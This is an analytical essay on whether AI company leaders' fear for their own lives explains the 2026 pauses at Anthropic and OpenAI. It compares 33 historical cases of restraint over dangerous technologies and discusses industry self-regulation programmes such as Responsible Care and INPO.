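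Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It probably matters much less for the world. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's median estimate is that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, since the rest of the research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

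Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The group's model has wide margins of error, but its estimates suggest that Anthropic has so far adopted a small part of what its chief executive thinks everyone should do.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong forum post, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the pause was real, though the evaluators inside the company might be able to.

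In OpenAI's November announcement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The two men wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. The proposal did not by itself restrain development. Nine years after Hedley's presentation, Brockman was asking for something like the coalition Hedley had suggested.

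OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

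### Why they keep building

Amodei gave his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits will be great and that authoritarian states must not build it first. If Anthropic stopped believing that safe AI was possible, he wrote, "we would stop". The Ethyl company, DuPont and Philip Morris made similar promises about their own products, and each kept the right to judge the evidence itself. Anthropic has gone somewhat further by delaying a model without waiting for proof of harm. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

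Many people in the industry believe that if their company stopped, its rivals would continue. Martin describes a "collective fatalism", in which people assume that if somebody can invent a technology, somebody will. He thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic could not protect its own staff by closing, because they would still face whatever OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company built.

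Someone who thinks his own company is the most careful has a further reason to keep building, even if he cares only about his own life. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, reports that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25 per cent. Dearnaley then supposes an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic leads and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. In that case, Amodei would double his own risk of dying, from 20 to 40 per cent, by giving up.

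This argument has two weaknesses. The leaders of several companies can each believe that theirs is the safest, and at most one of them is right. The argument also assumes that Anthropic does not make the others move faster. If the rest of the industry would move slowly enough without Anthropic to bring the risk below 20 per cent, Amodei would be safer if he stopped. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic makes up for this by setting an example that other companies copy, in what he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to gain influence over safety standards, which encourages others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

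Researchers who resign do not escape the danger either. A doctor who quit smoking in the 1950s removed most of his own risk, but Coxon faces the same risk from AI as before he left Anthropic. He probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Fear for his own life can explain his decision only if he expected his warning to change what the companies did.

### When fear of death favours building

Both of Amodei's essays cite his own health as a reason to build AI. In September he wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he had survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, slow progress will also lead to deaths, from diseases that AI could have cured sooner.

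The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known in 2014, developed this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing. Everyone now alive will die within about a century if nothing changes, so people who refuse the risk will still die.

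Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He then supposes that a superintelligence which turned out well would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of healthy young people in rich countries, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it gives each person more expected years of life when

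(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

On these assumptions, even a person who thinks that AI will probably kill him gains years on average by building it, as long as *p*, the chance that it kills him, is below about 97 per cent. This is because a small chance of a very long life outweighs the likely loss of 40 years.

The result depends heavily on how much people value the extra centuries. Someone who considers 1,400 years of life twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. For someone who considers 1,400 years only a tenth better, the limit is about 9 per cent. Bostrom's fuller models include this diminishing value, and he finds that high risks are still often worth taking.

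He also asks when to build. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of dying from AI is now 20 per cent. A man of 43, Amodei's age, has roughly a 0.4 per cent chance of dying in the next year from other causes. Leaving everything else aside, waiting a year improves his chance of surviving if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points. A man of 80 has about a 6 per cent chance of dying that year, so the delay would have to cut the risk by more than about 5 points. Selfish people of different ages can therefore want opposite policies. Most heads of AI companies are in their forties or fifties, so they have more reason to wait than an elderly investor.

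For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, because researchers can learn more about safety once they have the actual system to study. Amodei makes a similar point about the pause that Musk and others requested in 2023. He wrote that trying to solve the problem with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

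Bostrom deliberately counts only people already alive. Anyone who also cares about later generations has much more to lose from extinction and little to lose from a ten-year delay. The estimate of 1,400 years is also speculative. If ordinary medical research, or AI designed for narrow tasks, could slow ageing within a few decades, people would gain less by hurrying. The few people who decide would also be taking the risk for 8 billion others, many of whom would refuse it.

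These objections matter less to the question of what a selfish executive would do, because he need not consider future generations or ask anyone's permission. If he believes that AI will probably cure the diseases he would otherwise die of, his fear of death can be a reason to build it. No director of an asbestos or lead company could expect his product to extend his life. But an executive who also thought that a year's delay would make AI much safer should want the delay, provided that his rivals accepted it too. The calls for a coordinated slowdown are consistent with that position, though neither Amodei nor OpenAI gives fear of dying as the reason.

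### The charge of regulatory capture

Companies may also ask for rules to protect their market. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by obtaining rules that only large firms can afford to follow. David Sacks, an investor and former chief adviser on AI to President Trump, accuses the AI companies of it. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, to keep the companies careful. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

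Others dislike the companies' influence for different reasons. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business does not need to capture these regulations because it created them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Alexander replies that the story of a corporate plot is plainly false, because experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. The company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect, as Amodei did in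 2013. Alexander adds that such a plot would be very stupid.

His evidence is strong against the claim that executives invented the danger to sell their products, but it doesn't show that the rules they propose are free of self-interest. DuPont's scientists seem to have believed their ozone models, and the company still timed its support for limits to suit itself. Anthropic could afford mandatory audits more easily than a small competitor could.

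Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that companies that follow the new rules should remain liable for the harm they cause, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws. This part of his plan doesn't fit the charge well, because a company looking for protection would be expected to ask for the opposite. Liability, Sacks's preferred remedy, would be useless after an extinction because nobody would be left to sue. It might still make companies more careful about smaller disasters, such as another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

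Sacks's challenge to slow down without asking for anything in return is nevertheless a fair test of sincerity. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets it, since the company acted before any law required it to. But Amodei presented the delay alongside a request for legislation, to demonstrate the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a commercial motive, because spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best way to attract customers.

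### Pressure from outside

By November the companies were under political and legal pressure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, though it had not become law. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI and data centres. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already promised to make AI regulation a top priority. On 12 November, Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to stop them from developing more advanced models. The groups cited warnings from the companies' own executives.

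Anthropic also faced criticism from people it had once considered allies. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On 19 November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. Employees had influence too, because the companies compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them.

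Trump opposed a slowdown, saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. His officials were therefore unlikely to force the companies to slow down soon, but the new Congress might try. The pressure to slow down was still strong enough that the pauses cannot be credited to fear alone, even if the executives were sincerely afraid. OpenAI's pauses also followed embarrassing incidents that had become public.

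Investors' reactions were mixed. AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than $1 trillion. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company announced its training delay 11 days later, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened.

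The rise may have had another cause. Nolan reports that rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them when its shares rose. Anthropic has said it could extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

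## How often self-interest was enough, and which conditions mattered

Several heads of AI companies have said that their technology could kill them, and most of the time they have kept building it. To show how unusual that is, the table below compares 33 decisions using the same five questions. It lists a company's decisions separately where they differ. DuPont, for example, fought limits on CFCs in 1980 and asked for them in 1986. The table leaves out people with no power over the technology, such as the doctors who gave up smoking, and cases where a law simply ordered producers to stop.

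The last column gives one of five verdicts:

- *Unaided*: they held back mainly to protect themselves, and outside pressure was too weak to explain it.
- *Aided*: they held back mainly to protect themselves, but outside pressure was part of the reason.
- *Unproven*: they held back, but the evidence points to another main motive or leaves the motive open.
- *Carried on*: they knew of a danger to themselves and went ahead.
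- *No test*: the danger did not reach them, they could avoid it without restraint, or they did not believe in it.

A verdict is marked as disputed if a reasonable reader could change it and so alter one of the counts that follow.

| Decision | Who or what was in danger | Did they know? | Pressure to stop | Substitute | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFC substitutes, early 1980s | Families, decades later | Doubtful | Weak | None | Ended the research | No test |
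| DuPont, CFCs, 1986–88 | The firm; families later | Yes | Strong | Good | Promised a phase-out | Aided (disputed) |
| US government, CFCs, 1987 | Families, decades later | Yes | Strong | Good | Agreed to limits | Unproven |
| Midgley, leaded petrol, 1923 | Himself | Yes | Weak | Worse | Returned to the work | Carried on |
| Ethyl company, 1925 | The firm | Yes | Strong | Worse | Suspended sales | Aided |
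| Ethyl company, 1926 | Families | Warned, unconvinced | Weak | Worse | Resumed sales | No test |
| Philip Morris, early 1960s | Managers who smoked | Warned | Weak | None | Kept selling | No test |
| Liggett, 1996–97 | The firm | Yes | Strong | None | Limited its marketing | Aided |
| Asbestos makers, 1930s | Workers, not directors | Yes | Weak | Unclear | Hid the danger | No test |
| American asbestos companies, after 1973 | The firms | Yes | Strong | Good | Mostly stopped | Aided |
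| Soviet leaders, plague laboratory, 1937 | Themselves | Yes | None | Unclear | Moved it away | No test |
| Nixon, germ weapons, 1969–70 | His reputation | Partly | Some | Good | Renounced them | Unproven (disputed) |
| Soviet leaders, germ weapons, 1971 | Mostly other people | Partly | Weak | Good | Expanded the programme | No test |
| Gorbachev, germ weapons, 1990 | Mostly other people | Yes | Strong | Good | Kept the programme | No test |
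| Nuclear-armed rivals, use of the weapons | Themselves | Yes | Strong | Good | Held back | Aided (disputed) |
| Soviet officials, very large bomb, 1956 | Unclear | Partly | None | Good | Postponed, then scrapped it | Unproven (disputed) |
| Khrushchev and Sakharov, Tsar Bomba, 1961 | Hardly themselves | Yes | Weak | Good | Halved its yield | Unproven |
| Kennedy, atmospheric tests, 1962 | His family | Yes | Some | Good | Resumed them | Carried on |
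| Three governments, atmospheric tests, 1963 | Families | Yes | Strong | Good | Banned them | Unproven (disputed) |
| US government, superbombs, 1954–63 | Themselves, if used | Yes | Some | Good | Never built them | Unproven |
| Reagan, medium-range missiles, 1987 | Himself | Yes | Some | Good | Scrapped them | Unproven |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons, about 1990 | The white elite's position | Yes | Strong | None | Dismantled them | Unproven (disputed) |
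| Berg, tumour-virus DNA, 1971 | Himself and his staff | Suspected | Weak | Good | Postponed a step | Unaided (disputed) |
| Biologists, recombinant DNA, 1974 | Themselves and others | Suspected | Weak | Good | Paused | Unproven (disputed) |
| Biologists, mirror bacteria, 2024 | Everyone | Suspected | Weak | Good | Gave up the goal | Unproven (disputed) |
| Shoguns, guns, from 1607 | Their rule | Yes | None | Good | Limited other people's guns | Unaided (disputed) |
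| European princes, crossbows, after 1139 | Themselves | Yes | Weak | Worse | Kept using them | Carried on |
| Henry VIII, crossbows and handguns, 1541 | His rule | Yes | None | Good | Barred most subjects | Unproven (disputed) |
| European rulers, assassination, by the 1700s | Themselves | Yes | Weak | Good | Largely gave it up | Unproven (disputed) |
| US government, plots against Castro, 1960–65 | The president | Kennedy, reportedly | None | Unclear | Kept plotting | Carried on |
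| Heads of AI companies, 2015–25 | Themselves | Yes, they said so | Weak | None | Kept building | Carried on |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Themselves; the firm | Yes | Some | Worse | Paused twice | Unproven (disputed) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Themselves; the firm | Yes | Some | Worse | Delayed a model | Unproven (disputed) |

### Two counts

Of the 33 decisions, 26 tested whether self-preservation was enough to produce restraint. By the strict count, which includes only unaided restraint, it was enough in two: Berg's postponed experiment and the shoguns' gun controls. Only Berg was protecting his body. The loose count adds the five cases in which outside pressure helped, for a total of seven. In another five cases, people knew of a danger to themselves and went ahead.

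In both cases where self-interest worked unaided, restraint required little sacrifice. Berg gave up one step of one project, and the shoguns kept their own guns. Neither case proves that self-preservation was the only motive.

The next table shows how the counts would change if the disputed verdicts did.

| If this is true | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts stand | 2 | 7 |
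| Berg mainly wanted to protect other people | 1 | 6 |
| Peace, more than fear of revolt, explains the decline of Japanese guns | 1 | 6 |
| DuPont followed the science, as its leaders said | 2 | 6 |
| All three of these are true | 0 | 4 |
| Fear of nuclear retaliation counts as fear of the weapon itself | 3 | 7 |
| The biologists of 1974 and 2024 mainly feared for themselves | 4 | 9 |
| Henry VIII mainly feared armed subjects | 3 | 8 |
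| European rulers gave up assassination mainly to stay alive | 3 | 8 |
| Soviet officials in 1956 feared for their own lives | 3 | 8 |
| Self-interest was the main motive of Nixon, the 1963 test ban, South Africa, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | 12 |
| Every change that raises a count is right | 8 | 17 |

The strict count could therefore be from zero to eight, and even eight would be fewer than a third of the 26. The lower figures are more likely. Berg's inclusion depends on a later summary of his reasons, and historians still argue about Japan. Raising the count would mostly require assuming motives that nobody has documented. The exception is nuclear retaliation, where the facts are fairly clear and the disagreement is about how to classify them.

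### Substitutes and outside pressure

Decision-makers held back in 21 of the 33 cases, counting restraint for any motive. Two conditions, a good substitute and outside pressure, distinguish those cases well from the other 12.

| Share of decisions that led to restraint | Good substitute | Worse, unclear or no substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pressure or none | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Some or strong pressure | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

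Decision-makers never held back when they had neither a good substitute nor much pressure on them. This was the case for Midgley, the princes with crossbows and the heads of AI companies before 2026, although the danger could have killed them. Either a good substitute or strong pressure was usually enough on its own for some restraint.

The exceptions are the two Soviet decisions on germ weapons, in 1971 and 1990, and Kennedy's return to atmospheric tests in 1962. In all three, leaders went ahead even though they had a good substitute.

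The pattern is probably less consistent than it looks. Anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended, and a substitute seems better once people have adopted it. Producers who keep selling a dangerous technology also tend to deny that they have a substitute, as Ethyl's executives did. A reader who considered ordinary bows a good substitute for crossbows would classify that case differently, which would weaken the result. The table also counts a six-week delay the same as the end of an industry.

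### The other conditions

Fast, visible harm seems to lead to restraint mostly because other people see it. The deaths at Bayway soon led to bans on leaded petrol, but Midgley's own poisoning, which was just as obvious to him, did not stop him. Restraint can also come before any visible harm, as it did when biologists gave up work on mirror bacteria.

Berg worked close to the virus, which fits the idea that people show restraint when they aren't insulated from the danger, but the heads of AI companies expect no shelter from a disaster and build anyway. Insulation better explains why people felt no need to stop. Philip Morris's managers could quit smoking, and Soviet leaders had a plague laboratory moved out of their city in 1937. Both groups had a way to protect themselves while the technology stayed in use.

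Having few decision-makers helped the shoguns, who could regulate gunmaking without a rival's agreement. But having few decision-makers is not enough when they doubt the danger. The Ethyl partners had a patent monopoly in 1926 and resumed sales. Restraint also didn't always require that stopping be worthwhile even if others continued. It was for Berg, but DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs only once a treaty was going to bind its competitors.

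Mirror bacteria were easy to abandon because little would be lost by doing so. But having little to lose did not always lead to restraint. DuPont dropped its search for CFC substitutes in the early 1980s even though the search cost little.

A credible threat of regulation helped persuade DuPont to support limits on CFCs in 1986, but in the 1930s the threat of lawsuits led asbestos companies to hide the dangers of asbestos.

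Several of these conditions can't be separated. A good substitute, for example, lowers the stakes. Berg and the shoguns both had few people to consult and could benefit from acting alone, so neither case shows which of the two mattered more. For DuPont, the treaty, the substitute and new evidence of ozone loss all came at about the same time. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, far more than 33 decisions can cover. Larger studies of whole industries help a little, because they compare many firms facing the same danger.

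### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. Chemical companies feared that one careless firm could lead to regulation of them all. In 1989 their American trade association required its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care, which recommended more than 100 management practices.

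The association set no pollution targets, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company chose its own goals and graded its own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked by comparing the 130 or so firms that had joined by 1990 with those that stayed out. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty.

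Members started out polluting more than similar firms, and in the main analysis they also cleaned up more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members did improve, but no faster than they had before the programme. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warned against concluding that membership made firms worse, though they found no evidence that it made them better.

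Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise the method because few firms joined or left after 1990, so comparing each firm with itself over time reveals little. Some of the data on plants' output were also unreliable, since a plant whose production fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their own study, which tries to correct for the possibility that firms with particular pollution problems were more likely to join, found no overall reduction in pollution either.

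Inspection alone may not solve the problem. The association began requiring outside certification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents.

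King and Lenox's explanation is that the firms shared a reputation, and pollution hurt them only if it damaged that reputation. The explanation also applies to single companies. A chemical company can protect its position by changing what people think of it, whereas a fisherman has to protect the fish to keep catching them. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, found that trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public and the government already distrusted.

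### Nuclear operators as hostages

The American nuclear power industry had more success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history, Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in safety that followed. The companies were hostages of each other because a second accident at any reactor could have ruined them all.

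The institute's inspections are demanding. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the institute as a model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. Teams of about 20 people, many on loan from other operators, visited each of 66 sites every two years and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year the institute's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. StoneTurn (2011), a report on safety in the nuclear industry, calls this method "management by embarrassment". Plants with better grades also paid less for insurance.

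Embarrassment alone was not always enough. In the mid-1980s, INPO's inspectors repeatedly found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the plant to shut down, INPO attacked the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

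King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, call the nuclear regulator a "gorilla in the closet" that the chemical industry's programme lacked. According to StoneTurn, Rees also found that nuclear operators had founded INPO partly to escape stricter federal rules. INPO is therefore a case of aided restraint, in which the threat of regulation reinforced self-interest.

The two industries differed in other ways besides the regulator. There were far fewer nuclear operators than chemical firms, and government regulation limited competition among the nuclear operators. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, also listed compulsory membership and a strong leader from within the industry among the reasons INPO succeeded. Two industries are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

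Some critics give INPO less credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protesters who learned to find faults in individual plants. The system also missed a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion left only a thin layer of metal holding in the reactor's cooling water. Lochbaum (2017) blames managers who repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspections because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. Federal regulators had rated the plant among the best just before the corrosion was discovered.

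In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj argued that one AI company's mistake would hurt the others, as in nuclear power, and that the companies could copy the nuclear operators. AI companies share a reputation, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can close one by withdrawing its licence. Insurance would also be a weaker restraint. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and notes that commercial insurance cannot cover extinction.

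### Elites who share the flood

The geographer Jared Diamond has made the best-known argument that exposure to harm restrains elites. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, he says leaders are most likely to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense when they can escape the consequences. His American examples are rich people who live in gated compounds and drink bottled water. In Times Higher Education's *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, he calls an insulated elite "a blueprint for disaster" and asks why the Maya kings let their land be deforested.

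Diamond's counter-example is the Netherlands, where rich and poor live on drained land below sea level. In February 1953 a storm broke the dikes and drowned nearly 2,000 people, and the country then spent billions on stronger barriers. Dutch friends told him that their leaders compromise because they know everyone would drown together.

Archaeologists and anthropologists have criticized the ancient examples. *Questioning Collapse*, a volume of replies edited by McAnany and Yoffee, includes a chapter on the "myth" that Easter Islanders destroyed their own environment. Deborah Nichols, an anthropologist at Dartmouth College, says that the idea of societies choosing to fail is too simple, and questions whether Maya kings were so powerful. If they weren't, their insulation explains little, because they could not have saved the forests anyway.

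The modern cases support half of Diamond's argument. Insulation from the danger helps explain why the asbestos companies and the Soviet germ programme carried on. But several decision-makers who shared the danger also carried on, so exposure alone doesn't produce restraint. The Dutch also had an easier choice than most decision-makers in the table. Dikes cost money, but nobody had to give up a profitable product or a weapon to build them, and a stronger dike protects the people behind it whatever other countries do.

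### What other collections found

The research group AI Impacts, in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, draws lessons from three cases where the main issue is harm to other people: cooling the planet artificially, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The possible gains were very large. Artificial cooling, for example, might prevent $1–10 trillion in damage a year and cost about a thousandth of that.

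Social norms were the main restraint in these cases, especially when enforceable rules supported them. A drug company that infected volunteers in violation of medical ethics could have lost its reputation and perhaps its business. Regulators also had reason to be cautious because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom thanks them for approving something good. The people who could say no in these cases often did not stand to profit, whereas in most of the 33 decisions the same people weighed the danger and collected the benefit.

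In both sets of cases, scientists had most influence early on, as they did with mirror bacteria. Both sets also share the weakness that it is often unclear who could have captured the gains, as AI Impacts admits. A company that gives up profits it could never have collected hasn't shown much restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible further case that the group has not investigated. DuPont would be a poor example of restraint, since it expected to profit from the move away from CFCs.

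Matthijs Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog covers a wider range of abandoned technologies and is more hopeful. He finds that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Lists like his can also pass on mistakes, and his includes the supposed 250-year Japanese ban on firearms.

Maas names three features that seem to have helped people hold back without an agreement: a long development with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. Mirror bacteria had the first of these. A single institution controlled leaded petrol, but its makers went ahead anyway. In 2022 Maas judged that all three features were missing or weaker in AI. The public has since grown more hostile to AI, but AI companies now earn money from each generation of models while they build the next.
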